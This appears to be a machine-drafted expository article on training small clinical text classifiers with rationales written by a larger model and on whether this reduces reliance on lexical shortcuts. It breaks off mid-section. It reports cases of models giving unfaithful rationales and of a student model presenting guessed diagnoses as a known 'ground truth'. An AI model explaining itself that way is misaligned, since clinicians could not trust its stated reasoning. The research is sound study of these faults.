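# Training Clinical Text Classifiers on Rationales Written by a Larger Language Model: Does It Reduce Reliance on Lexical Shortcuts?

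## Clinical classifiers, written rationales and lexical shortcuts

A clinical text classifier is a language model that takes a medical note and outputs one label from a fixed list. The label may be a diagnosis, a billing code or a triage level, which is where and how soon someone should see the patient. *Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025) used a typical set of notes, written by nurses while answering calls to Health Link 811, a telephone advice line in Alberta, Canada. The classifier had to place each note in one of 12 categories, from home care to going to the emergency department at once.

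Some researchers now train small clinical text classifiers to produce a rationale as well as a label. The rationale is a short explanation, written by a larger language model, of why a note has its label. It serves as an auxiliary training target, an extra output intended to improve the model's main output. One hope is that a classifier trained this way will use the clinical facts in a note and depend less on words that tend to appear alongside a label.

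### Fine-tuning, teachers and students

Developers usually build a classifier by fine-tuning, which means taking a model that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text and adjusting its parameters (its internal numbers) on labelled examples. They typically adjust the parameters to lower the average cross-entropy loss. For each note, the model assigns a probability to every possible label, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct one. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 2.30 for 0.1. The formula doesn't depend on which words in the note produced the probability, so a model can lower its loss by relying on lexical shortcuts.

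Label-only training, the control condition in most studies, is fine-tuning on notes and labels without rationales. When studies add rationales, a larger model (the teacher) writes them and a smaller model (the student) learns from them. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a teacher with 540 billion parameters and students with as few as 220 million. After training, its students work without the teacher.

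A teacher model often receives the label before it writes a rationale, which makes the rationale label-conditioned. Hasan and colleagues, for example, gave a language model a nurse's note and the nurse's decision, and asked why the nurse had made that decision. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark of emergency department diagnoses, also includes label-conditioned rationales, and describes them as post-hoc explanations of known labels rather than true records of reasoning.

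### Why small models, and why a machine writes the rationales

Privacy is the main reason to train a small classifier instead of using the large model, which can presumably assign a label if it can explain it. Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, point out that protected health information generally cannot leave the institution, and that a hosted model changes between releases, so a hospital has to keep revalidating it. *CardioLM* (2026), on language models for cardiology, says that European hospitals must often process patient data on their own computers, where a model with billions of parameters may need specialised hardware. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) notes that dental schools and small research networks may be unable to obtain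 that hardware.

Small models are also cheaper and faster to run. Mansuri and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model to extract the age of brain bleeds from scan reports, using labels (no rationales) from GPT-4o, a hosted OpenAI model. They estimated the running cost at $0.00016 per report on a local machine, against $0.0024 for GPT-4o at standard prices, although they based the local figure on published speed benchmarks, not their own timing. Much smaller models are adequate for some tasks. Vedula, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction*, trained student models about a thousand times smaller than modern large models to identify diseases, drugs and symptoms. A student took 0.14 seconds per note and GPT-4o took 1.66, but the student ran on four top-end data-centre processors, which few hospitals own. Speed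 and memory use also vary with size among small models. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model needed 13 milliseconds per sample and 4.4 gigabytes of memory, while a three-billion-parameter model needed 36 milliseconds and 8.5 gigabytes.

Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, reviewed comparisons of larger and smaller versions of the same models and concluded that the smaller ones depend more on accidental patterns in their training data. A remedy for shortcuts is therefore most needed in the models that hospitals can run most easily.

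Clinicians could write the explanations themselves, but their time is expensive. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, paid annotators with medical training £10 per document to highlight the evidence for each billing code in 150 hospital discharge summaries. Google's Gemini 2-Flash did the same for about 122,000 documents, which would have cost over £1.2 million at the human rate. Writing explanations would presumably take clinicians longer than highlighting. The human annotators did not always agree, either. When a second annotator checked some of the codes in 13 documents, the words the two annotators chose had an overlap score of only 53 out of 100.

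Large collections of human rationales exist where people already produce them as part of their work. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*, obtained 99,125 highlighted rationales from US cancer registries, where specialists mark the supporting text whenever they overrule an automatic coder during quality control.

Nurses and models also write rationales differently. For one caller with earache, the Alberta nurse recorded a checklist item covering moderate pain, or severe pain that treatment under the guideline had not controlled. The model's rationale for the same call began, "Persistent severe ear pain without fever or infection signs requires timely medical evaluation". It is more fluent and mentions findings that the checklist item leaves out. Both model-written samples that Hasan and colleagues print, this one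 and one about abdominal pain, end with "ensure appropriate treatment", which a student model could learn to reproduce without learning any medicine.

### An invented example: "chest pain"

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 1,000 triage notes, each labeled "emergency department" or "no emergency". Half the notes contain the phrase "chest pain", and nurses sent 450 of those 500 patients to the emergency department. They sent 50 of the other 500.

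The hospital then lends the classifier to a second site. Staff there fill in a template that puts either "denies chest pain" or "reports chest pain" into every note, and half the patients are emergencies.

| Per 1,000 notes | Emergency | No emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Training site, phrase present | 450 | 50 |
| Training site, phrase absent | 50 | 450 |
| Second site, phrase present | 500 | 500 |
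| Second site, phrase absent | 0 | 0 |

The rule "phrase present means emergency" is right for 900 of 1,000 notes (90%) at the training site. At the second site, it labels everyone an emergency and is right 50% of the time. Templates like this are a realistic hazard. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) warns that templated text differs between sites and specialties and changes over time.

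Training with cross-entropy loss favors the rule. A model that always predicts 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A model that predicts 0.9 when the phrase is present and 0.1 when it is absent has an average loss of 0.33 at the training site, so it removes more than half of the loss without using any other information about the patients. At the second site, the same model predicts 0.9 for everyone and has an average loss of 1.20, much higher than if it always predicted 0.5.

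Suppose one training note describes a 58-year-old man who is sweating and has had chest pain for 40 minutes, spreading to his left arm. A teacher might write, "Chest pain that spreads to the arm, with sweating, suggests a heart attack and needs emergency assessment." For one of the 50 chest-pain patients whom nurses did not send, it might write, "Pain that began after lifting boxes and worsens on pressing suggests muscle strain." To reproduce these sentences, the student has to pick up the spread of the pain, the sweating and the lifting, none of which the phrase rule uses. But a less detailed rationale could just state the shortcut, as in "The patient has chest pain, which requires emergency care."

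### What is and is not a lexical shortcut

A lexical shortcut is a word or phrase that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, and so fails when the data change. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes shortcuts from spurious correlations, which are often confused. A spurious correlation is a relationship in the data between the label and a feature irrelevant to the intended task. It becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) show that models do not necessarily rely on every such correlation. They tested ten word patterns that correlated with the labels in a large dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other. BERT, a widely used model, relied on nine of the patterns, while RoBERTa, a similar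 model trained on the same data, relied on six. Counting words in clinical notes can therefore suggest a shortcut, but confirming it requires testing the trained model.

"Chest pain" can be a lexical shortcut, but it is also a useful clinical clue. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) defines two measures that help describe such cases. A word's probability of necessity is how likely the correct label is to change if the word is replaced. Its probability of sufficiency is how likely the word is to produce the label when added to a text that lacks both. When the task is to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, a director's name scores low on both measures, and a model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, so even a perfect classifier has to use it together with the words around it. The same is true of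 "chest pain" and "denies". The phrase rule wrongly treats "chest pain" as sufficient. Hiding the phrase from the model would be a poor solution, and Joshi and colleagues found that removing necessary words from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance.

Researchers disagree about which correlations between words and labels are spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts two views. On the first, any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, since understanding language should require more than one word. On the second, a correlation is spurious only if no direct causal link explains it. The link between "chest pain" and emergencies is spurious on the first view and largely legitimate on the second. The definition used here avoids the dispute because it is based on what happens when the data change.

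Label noise is a different problem, in which the recorded label is wrong. Li and colleagues found billing codes with no support in the discharge summary, which they attributed mostly to mistakes by the original coders. When Vedula and colleagues had medical students review 120 apparent false alarms in disease extraction, 73% were correct answers that the reference labels had missed. In the invented example, by contrast, the 50 chest-pain patients whom nurses did not send have correct labels, and the rule is wrong about them. Noise still matters for rationales, because a teacher that sees a wrong label may produce a confident argument for it. *EarlyDx* guards against this by requesting rationales only for diagnoses that the evidence at least partly supports.

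Clinical bias is broader than either. It covers any systematic disadvantage to a group of patients, including disadvantages that come from who gets tested or treated rather than from wording. Bias and shortcuts overlap when the shortcut is a word about the patient, such as a gender word, but not when it is a symptom like "chest pain" that isn't tied to a patient group. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) swapped a single gender word while holding the clinical evidence constant, and a model's answers changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases across 16 diseases for which gender is diagnostically irrelevant.

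### The scores, and three separate questions

Studies in this field mainly report accuracy, F1 and ROC-AUC. Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct. F1 combines precision (the share of a model's positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). Macro F1 averages F1 over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case, where 0.5 is chance level.

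The choice of metric matters when classes are uneven. The Alberta training notes include 33,633 examples of the most common category and 239 of the rarest, so Hasan and colleagues rely mainly on macro F1. Metzner and colleagues trained a model to sort pathology reports by 69 cancer sites, and it reached an accuracy of 0.885 but a macro F1 of only 0.567. ROC-AUC can also overstate performance on rare classes. One of Mansuri and colleagues' models had a ROC-AUC of 0.947 for old brain bleeds but an F1 of 0.400, on a test set with only six such cases.

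None of these scores reveals a shortcut unless the test data changes. The phrase rule scores 0.90 on all three at the training site, but at the second site its accuracy and ROC-AUC are 0.50 and its macro F1 is 0.33. A same-source test uses data from the same source as the training data, where shortcuts still work. A shifted test uses data in which the link between shortcut and label is broken or altered.

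Accuracy can rise without any fall in shortcut reliance. Suppose rationales help the student find 30 of the 50 emergencies that lack the phrase, but it continues to label every "chest pain" note an emergency. Its accuracy at the training site rises from 90% to 93%, but at the second site it still labels everyone an emergency. Shortcut reliance can also fall while accuracy drops. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film plots, then compared ordinary training with a method that penalises reliance on any cue whose link to the label varies between training sources. On same-source tests, the shortcut-resistant method scored lower than ordinary training in all nine comparisons, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. When the researchers reversed the shortcut, it scored higher in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1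 points. Most clinical studies of rationales report accuracy on same-source tests, where a gain cannot show that shortcut reliance fell and a small loss does not show that the method failed.

The remaining question is whether the rationales the student writes are faithful. A rationale is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reflects what produced the prediction. When a rationale consists of passages highlighted in the note, researchers can test faithfulness by deleting text. Li and colleagues check whether the highlighted words alone are enough to reproduce the model's performance and whether removing them lowers it. A freely written rationale is not part of the note, so it has to be tested less directly. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that asking a language model to explain itself cannot ensure a faithful explanation, because the answer is only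 a sequence of probable next words.

Sometimes the mismatch between label and rationale is visible. Hasan and colleagues print the outputs of several students for an infant with repeated episodes of gasping, whose correct label was to go to the emergency department now. One student wrote that the episodes "require immediate evaluation" but chose a doctor's visit within 24 hours. Another chose the right label but gave an inaccurate rationale. More often the mismatch would be hidden. A student could label the 58-year-old man an emergency because of the phrase "chest pain" alone, then write a convincing rationale about his arm and his sweating. A rationale can also be faithful without being medically sound. A student that wrote "emergency, because the note contains the words chest pain" would be accurately describing its reliance on a shortcut.

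## How the second training objective works and why it might help

Much of the work on training with rationales builds on distilling step-by-step, the method that Hsieh and colleagues introduced in 2023.

### Distilling step-by-step

To obtain rationales, the researchers wrote about ten worked examples for each task, each with an input, a rationale and a label. They gave PaLM, the Google model that served as the teacher, these examples followed by a new input, and PaLM produced a rationale and then a label. In one of their illustrations, the question is about carpeting a room 11 feet by 15, and the rationale includes the rule that area is length times width. A small model might otherwise need many examples to learn this rule.

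PaLM did not see the correct label, so it could write a rationale for a wrong one. When the student then trained on human labels, the label and the rationale for the same input could contradict each other. Label-conditioned rationales avoid this problem but create others.

The students were T5 models, which map text to text, so one network can produce either a label or a sentence. Each training input appears twice, once with a prefix for "label" and once with a prefix for "rationale". Neither output serves as input to the other, so the two tasks affect each other only through their shared parameters.

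Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = L_label + λ · L_rationale

L_label = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

L_rationale = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(x_i), r_i)

Each sum runs over the N training examples, where x_i is an input, y_i is its label and r_i is its rationale. The student is f, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The weight λ sets how much the rationales count, and λ = 0 gives label-only training.

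A rationale consists of many tokens (words or parts of words), which the student predicts one at a time. For a rationale of T tokens, the loss is

ℓ(f(x), r) = − Σ ln p(r_t | x, r_1, …, r_(t−1))

with the sum running from t = 1 to T. Implementations often divide it by T. While the student is training, the earlier tokens in this formula are the teacher's and not its own, which becomes important when a label comes after the rationale.

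Suppose a triage student gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and each token of the rationale a probability of 0.5. The label loss is 0.11 and the rationale loss per token is 0.69. With λ = 1, the rationale contributes 87% of the total loss of 0.80. Training therefore keeps changing the parameters long after a shortcut predicts most of the labels correctly. In *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) weighted the two losses equally, while Hasan and colleagues settled on 0.7 for the label and 0.3 for the rationale.

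After training, the student receives each input with the "label" prefix and writes only a label, so it runs as fast as a student of the same size trained only on labels. A clinician could still request a rationale by using the other prefix, but that requires a separate run and doesn't affect the label.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Hsieh and colleagues tested the method on four public benchmarks. e-SNLI and ANLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, CQA contains commonsense questions, and SVAMP contains arithmetic word problems. In the best-known result, a 220-million-parameter student trained on labels and rationales for 12.5% of the e-SNLI training set (about 69,000 examples) beat a label-only student trained on all 549,367. Students trained with rationales needed 25% of the data on ANLI, 75% on CQA and 80% on SVAMP to beat label-only students trained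 on all of it. With 80% of the ANLI data, a 770-million-parameter student trained with rationales also beat PaLM itself, while a label-only student of the same size could not do so even with all the data.

The researchers also compared parallel targets with a single target sequence, in which the student writes the rationale and then the label. These are the accuracies (%) of the 220-million-parameter student with all the training data:

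| Benchmark | Label-only | Rationale, then label, in one sequence | Parallel targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 88.38 | 88.88 | 89.51 |
| ANLI | 43.58 | 43.50 | 49.58 |
| CQA | 62.19 | 61.37 | 63.29 |
| SVAMP | 62.63 | 63.00 | 65.50 |

Training with parallel targets did best on every benchmark, while training with a single sequence did slightly worse than label-only training on two. With full data, the gains from parallel targets were small except on ANLI. The SVAMP test set has only 200 problems, so a gain of 2.9 points is about six problems. The effect of the teacher's size varied by benchmark. Rationales from GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, gave nearly all of the gain on CQA and most of it on ANLI, but almost none on SVAMP.

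PaLM and T5 are now old models, and many later students have between one and eight billion parameters. A more lasting limitation is that all these tests used data from the same source as the training data. The results show that rationales can replace some labelled data, but they cannot show what the students relied on. Chen and colleagues came closer by training students on either e-SNLI or ANLI and testing them on the other. However, they report how well the students' confidence matched their accuracy in that test, which doesn't show what the students relied on either.

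### Four ways to combine the rationale and the label

Researchers have combined inputs, labels and rationales in four main ways. They differ in whether the label can depend on a rationale when the classifier is in use.

| Arrangement | What the student learns | Can the label depend on a rationale at test time? |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel targets | Note → label, and separately note → rationale | No. The outputs share parameters only. |
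| Rationale-first training | Note → rationale → label | Yes, on the rationale the student has just written. |
| Label-first training | Note → label → rationale | No. The label is complete before the rationale begins. |
| Rationale as an extra input | Note and rationale → label | Yes, if another model or a person supplies one. |

A model can be trained on labels and rationales in parallel without prefixes. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives one network two output components. One predicts the label from the network's internal state at the last word of the input. The other, used only during training, learns to write out the input, the rationale and the label in sequence. Because the network processes text from left to right, the label component has no access to the rationale.

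Rationale-first training lets a student work through a problem in steps, which helps when the problem requires them. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared it with label-only training on 18 tasks in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, using a seven-billion-parameter student. Accuracy rose by more than 40% on all four arithmetic datasets but fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. The gains tended to be larger on harder tasks. Sorting triage notes into categories is probably closer to ordinary classification than to arithmetic, so rationale-first training might lower accuracy in clinical use too.

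A student trained to write the label first can stop after the label. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, compared the two orders using three small students and three question-answering datasets. Label-first training scored higher than rationale-first training in all nine combinations, by 0.6 to 9.0 points. Since the label-first students chose an answer before writing any rationale, the benefit of the rationales must come from how training changed the students' parameters. Rationale-first training also beat label-only training in all nine combinations, including on CQA, where Hsieh and colleagues had seen a small loss. The effect of writing the rationale first evidently varies with the student as well as the task.

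Supplying the rationale as an extra input lets the classifier use it most directly when predicting the label, but someone then has to produce a rationale for every new note. Hsieh and colleagues rejected this arrangement because it would keep the large model in use. As a compromise, *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (2026), which describes a classifier of toxic messages, adds the teacher's rationale to each message during training and leaves it out afterwards. The paper acknowledges the drawback that the classifier learns on one form of input and then has to work on another.

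### Rationales from a teacher that knows the answer

Rationale-first training has a similar mismatch between training and use, especially when the rationales are label-conditioned. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) write such a rationale as R(X, y) because it depends on both the patient record X and the correct label y. Rationale-first training uses the sequence X → R(X, y) → y.

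During training, the student predicts the label after reading a rationale written by a teacher that knew the label. The rationale often makes the label obvious. If it ends with "suggests muscle strain", the student can predict "no emergency" without using the note. After training, the student has to write the rationale itself, without knowing the label, and then predict the label from it. If its own rationales point to the right label for 80% of patients and it always follows them, it will be right for 80% of patients, even if it could predict every label perfectly from the teacher's rationales. The student may also use a lexical shortcut when writing the rationale. For example, the phrase "chest pain" may lead it to write "suggests a heart attack" and then predict an emergency.

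In label-first training, the student produces the label before the rationale (X → y → R(X, y)), which is the order the teacher followed. In the dementia experiments of Su and colleagues, this reversed the harm caused by rationale-first training. A milder mismatch remains, which Hasan and colleagues tried to reduce. The student is trained to explain correct labels, but in use it has to explain its own predictions, some of which are wrong. This can make the rationale worse but doesn't affect the label, because the student produces the label first.

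In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) illustrate how large the mismatch can be. They trained a model to answer commonsense questions from the question and a human-written rationale. When tested with human rationales, its accuracy was 21.3 points higher than that of a model that saw only the question, but when the same model was tested with rationales from another trained model, its accuracy was 6.2 points lower than the question-only model's.

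Label-conditioned rationales can also teach a student to present a guess as the known answer. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026), the teacher saw a case report and its diagnosis and was told not to reveal the diagnosis until the end. It still wrote phrases such as "the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy" in the middle of its reasoning. The student trained on these rationales announced a "ground truth" in 33.9% of 2,000 test cases, although it had received no diagnosis, and 89.1% of those announcements named the wrong disease. Its accuracy was 2.7% after a wrong announcement and 20.5% when it made none. Deleting the phrases from the training text raised overall accuracy from 17.2% to 19.6%.

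Removing a phrase with a text filter doesn't change how the teacher arrived at the rationale. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated this problem. A model wrote solutions to 935 maths problems, either without seeing the answers or after being shown each answer and asked to reach it. The researchers kept only correct solutions and trained a copy of the model on each set. On a standard maths test, the copy trained on the unaided solutions scored 95.1% and the other scored 78.9%. Most of the drop came from asking the model to reach the given answer. When the prompt still showed the answer but only asked for a final check against it, the score was 93.7%.

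Lee and colleagues found no such penalty on multiple-choice tests. Choosing a triage level or a billing code from a fixed list is more like multiple choice than like deriving a solution, so a loss of 16 points is probably a poor guide to clinical classification. The finding about prompts may carry over better. Hasan and colleagues asked why a nurse made a decision, which prompts a model to argue for a known answer. Models can also argue for wrong answers. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) reports that a teacher given false answers to 44 science questions adopted them 59.1% of the time, about 46 points more than chance would explain.

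With parallel targets, the student doesn't predict the label from the rationale, so these errors can't affect the label directly. Conditioning the rationale on the label still changes what the student learns. The student has to infer y to write R(X, y) from X alone, so part of the rationale loss duplicates the label loss.

### The argument for less shortcut reliance

Training the student to write rationales might make its labels less dependent on shortcuts, even though it doesn't write rationales in use. The argument has three premises. First, the rationale names the facts that determine the label. Second, to write the rationale, the student has to represent those facts in its shared layers, the stages of calculation that serve both outputs. Third, the label output then uses those facts instead of the shortcut.

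The most direct support comes from simulated agents, not text classifiers. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for picking the odd one out among several objects. In training, the correct object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could succeed by attending to any of the three. In testing, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained on reward alone mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning only one feature, such as shape, chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, although using it had earned no more reward in training than using either of the other two.

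Clinical researchers hope for this effect, and the agents gained it from an auxiliary training target that they didn't need at test time. But the conditions were favourable. The simulation generated the explanations, so they were always correct and always named the intended feature. A hospital's teacher model has to find the relevant facts in a note by itself, and the student has already learned many word associations before it sees any of the hospital's notes.

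### Does the rationale name the right facts?

The first premise holds only if the rationale carries information about the clinical facts beyond what the label and the shortcut already give. In the "chest pain" example, 500 training notes contain the phrase, and 450 of them are emergencies. Suppose the pain spreads to the arm in half of the emergencies, the patient is short of breath in the other half, and the pain began after lifting in the remaining 50 notes.

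A detailed teacher names the relevant finding in each note. A shallow teacher writes one of two sentences: "The patient has chest pain, which requires emergency care" or "The patient's chest pain does not require emergency care." Now compare a student that detects only the phrase with one that reads the findings. The first cannot tell the 500 notes apart, so the best it can do is to predict each label or rationale with a probability equal to its frequency. Treating each rationale as a single unit, the average losses are:

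| Loss per chest-pain note | Student that detects only the phrase | Student that reads the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.33 | 0 |
| Shallow teacher's rationale | 0.33 | 0 |
| Detailed teacher's rationale | 0.95 | 0 |

The label and the phrase together determine the shallow teacher's sentence, so training the student to write it adds a second copy of the label loss. This has the same effect as doubling the weight on the label, and it provides no new training signal for using the details about the arm or the breathing. The detailed teacher's rationales add a further 0.62 to the loss, and the student can remove this extra loss only by telling the two kinds of emergency apart.

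The extra loss has to come from clinical facts, though. A teacher that varied its wording at random would also raise the loss, without teaching the student anything about patients. Relevant facts are not always useful either. Su and colleagues point out that a medically sound explanation may stress risk factors that are common among patients with and without the disease. A student could learn to mention high blood pressure in every rationale without getting better at telling the two groups apart.

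Ratings of PaLM's rationales suggest that some of the benefit doesn't depend on good explanations. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score samples of the rationales from 1 to 5 for coherence, relevance and helpfulness. The e-SNLI rationales got the lowest average, 2.42, against 4.63 for SVAMP. When GPT-4 scored each sample four times, the e-SNLI average rose to 3.49 but was still the lowest. Yet on e-SNLI, 12.5% of the data had been enough to beat label-only training. The ratings come from only one model and a small sample.

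### Does the student use what it learns to write?

Even a detailed rationale doesn't guarantee that its facts are available to the label output. A student can copy "sweating" from the note as it generates the rationale, without combining the word with anything else. With parallel targets, the prefix is part of the input, so the same parameters can also process a note differently depending on which output comes next. The student might represent the spread of the pain only when the prefix calls for a rationale. The design Xu and colleagues used removes the prefix, so both outputs use the same encoding of the note. But the rationale component can still draw on individual words that the label component doesn't use.

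Wadhwa and colleagues found some evidence that rationales change how a model produces its label. They examined GPT-2 students at each layer, using questions that all of the students answered correctly. In 80% of these cases, the label-first student gave the right answer a probability above 0.6 by layer 32, while the label-only student reached that level only at layer 44. The label-first student could have reached the answer at an earlier layer by using either facts or shortcuts.

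The third premise is the least well supported, because the loss function doesn't require it to hold. In a modified version of the invented example, all patients with chest pain at the training site are emergencies, no other patients are, and all patients with lifting injuries have back pain. A student could then predict every label from whether the phrase "chest pain" appears, while generating every rationale from the findings. Both losses would be zero, so further training would change nothing. At the second site, given a description of chest pain that began after lifting, the student might generate a rationale that suggests muscle strain but still label the patient an emergency.

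If the 50 exceptions are put back, the label loss rewards the student for using the findings, with or without rationales. Training on rationales may make this easier to learn, because the student has already learned to recognise the findings and only has to connect them to the label.

Lampinen and colleagues trained agents in much the same position as this student. Several features predicted reward perfectly, and the agents usually learned to use the one that was explained. Sharing layers can therefore be enough to make a model use the explained feature, even when the loss doesn't require it. Wiegreffe and colleagues caution that a large model may learn labels and rationales equally well without using the same information for both. In the label-first T5 models they tested, however, the two outputs were related, as they responded similarly to noise in the input and depended on similar input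 words.

Other evidence suggests a weaker connection between a student's rationales and its labels. Chen and colleagues argue that distilling step-by-step neglects the link between the two tasks. Using samples of 50 test questions per benchmark, they measured the correlation between the quality of the student's rationale, as rated by GPT-4, and the correctness of its label. It was 0.66 on CQA, 0.26 on ANLI, 0.12 on SVAMP and 0.05 on e-SNLI, and only the CQA figure was statistically significant. They then added a third loss that makes the internal representations of the two outputs more similar. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on SVAMP, 1.6 on ANLI and 0.6 on CQA, and did not change on e-SNLI.

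*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes a similar pattern with highlighted rationales. In an earlier comparison, training a model to find the highlighted words as a second task worked less well than directly adjusting how much attention the model paid to them. One explanation the paper offers is that only some of what the model learns from the second task carries over to classification through the shared parameters. If so, a clinical student model might learn to name the right findings but only partly use them when choosing labels.

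### Other reasons accuracy might rise

Training on rationales could also make a student more accurate for reasons unrelated to clinical facts. One is regularisation, which means keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely. A student that also has to write sentences may be less able to memorise quirks of the labels.

Xu and colleagues tested the regularisation explanation by keeping the extra writing task but removing the rationales, so that the second component learned to reproduce only the input and the label. Across seven language tasks, an eight-billion-parameter student averaged 86.3 as an ordinary classifier, 87.5 with rationales, and 86.0 with the writing task but no rationales. These results count against regularisation, as does their finding that rationales attached to the wrong inputs hurt performance.

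The results for their three-billion-parameter student are less clear. It averaged 77.3 with an ordinary classifier, 81.6 with rationales and 78.4 with the writing task alone, so about a quarter of the gain needed no rationales. Its biggest improvement was on COPA, a test of cause and effect, where its score rose from 72.2 to 89.2 with rationales and to 91.4 with the writing task alone. These are single training runs, but they show why researchers need this control before they attribute a gain to the content of the rationales.

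Rationales may also help a general-purpose student by exposing it to more medical vocabulary, regardless of what they explain. Hasan and colleagues cite the success of training on specialist text as a reason for first training their student on rationales alone. A fair test of this explanation would train a control student on the same amount of medical text unrelated to the notes.

In the closest test outside medicine, Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each rationale with the 15 words closest in meaning to the label. The students did about as well as those trained only on labels, so related vocabulary alone was not enough. But when they instead used the 15 words from each rationale that most influenced the label, the students did about as well as with full rationales, even when the words were shuffled. For the man with chest pain, a list such as "arm, sweating, heart, emergency" might work as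 well as the teacher's sentence. Rationales may help by naming facts, but the results fit equally well with students learning a larger set of word associations, some of which could be shortcuts themselves.

Finally, a rationale provides far more training signal per note than a label alone. A student that guesses evenly among 12 triage categories has a label loss of 2.48. If it assigns a probability of 0.5 to each token of a 30-token rationale, its total loss on the rationale is 20.8. The extra signal could explain good results with few labels, but it would help the student learn shortcuts as well as facts.

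The amount of data can also distort comparisons in the other direction. In *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026), the best student trained with rationales scored 0.767 on a same-source test, while a label-only student scored 0.868. But the label-only student had 8,000 labelled records, while the rationale-trained student had 2,400, plus 778 rationales. The label-only student also did better on two of three shifted tests and nearly tied on the third. With such different amounts of data, the scores can't show whether the rationales helped or hurt.

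## Shortcuts found in clinical text and how reliance on them is measured

Real clinical datasets contain word patterns that predict their labels, as in the invented "chest pain" example. Researchers have found them by hiding part of the text, comparing groups of test cases, editing words and testing models on data from other hospitals. These methods measure different things, so a classifier can do well on one and badly on another.

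### Accuracy from part of the input

Each example in MedNLI, a dataset for testing inference from clinical notes, pairs a sentence from an intensive-care patient's medical history with a short statement. The task is to decide whether the statement is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. Physicians wrote one statement of each kind for every sentence, so a model that sees only the statement should be no more accurate than guessing, which is right 33.3% of the time.

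*MedNLI Is Not Immune* (Herlihy and Rudinger, 2021) reports that a simple word-based classifier trained on MedNLI's statements alone scored 62.6% on the test set. *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018), which introduced MedNLI, reports a similar score of 61.9%. The same kind of classifier scored 67.0% and 53.9% on two general datasets, so using physicians as annotators did not prevent shortcuts.

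False statements often described good health, with phrases such as "normal breathing", "normal creatinine" and "no history of falls". Possibly true statements tended to mention common conditions and habits, such as obesity and smoking. True statements often contained "possible" or replaced a specific term with a general one, such as "antibiotic" for clindamycin. Each of the most predictive terms appeared in fewer than 0.5% of its class's training examples, so the classifier must have combined many weak cues. Length was not a cue, since statements averaged between five and six words in all three classes.

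The measure is a classifier's accuracy when given only part of the input, minus the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. A classifier that uses only the presence of "chest pain" in a triage note is right 90% of the time at the training site, compared with 50% for the most common label, a gain of 40 points. For MedNLI the gain is 29.3 points. These gains show that the datasets contain cues a model could use, but not that a model given the full input uses them. A small gain would not rule out shortcuts that depend on both parts of the input, such as words that the sentence and statement share.

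The result is harder to interpret when one part of the text influences the other. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, found that models detecting depression from interview transcripts focused on questions about past mental health problems when they had access to the interviewer's words. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, then trained models on only the interviewer's words in three collections of interviews. On an Italian collection of 116 people, one model reached a macro F1 of 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participants' words.

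In the American interviews, the predictive questions included "Do you still go to therapy now?" An interviewer presumably asks this because of an earlier answer, so the question carries information about the participant. A model that depends on it would still fail with a different interview script. The interviewer's words also weren't always more predictive than the participant's. On the 47 test interviews of the DAIC-WOZ collection, the same type of model scored 0.53 from the interviewer's words and 0.68 from the participants', although the two scores had been nearly equal on the data used to choose the model settings.

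### Cases where the shortcut fails

Another measure compares test cases in which the shortcut gives the right label with cases in which it gives the wrong one:

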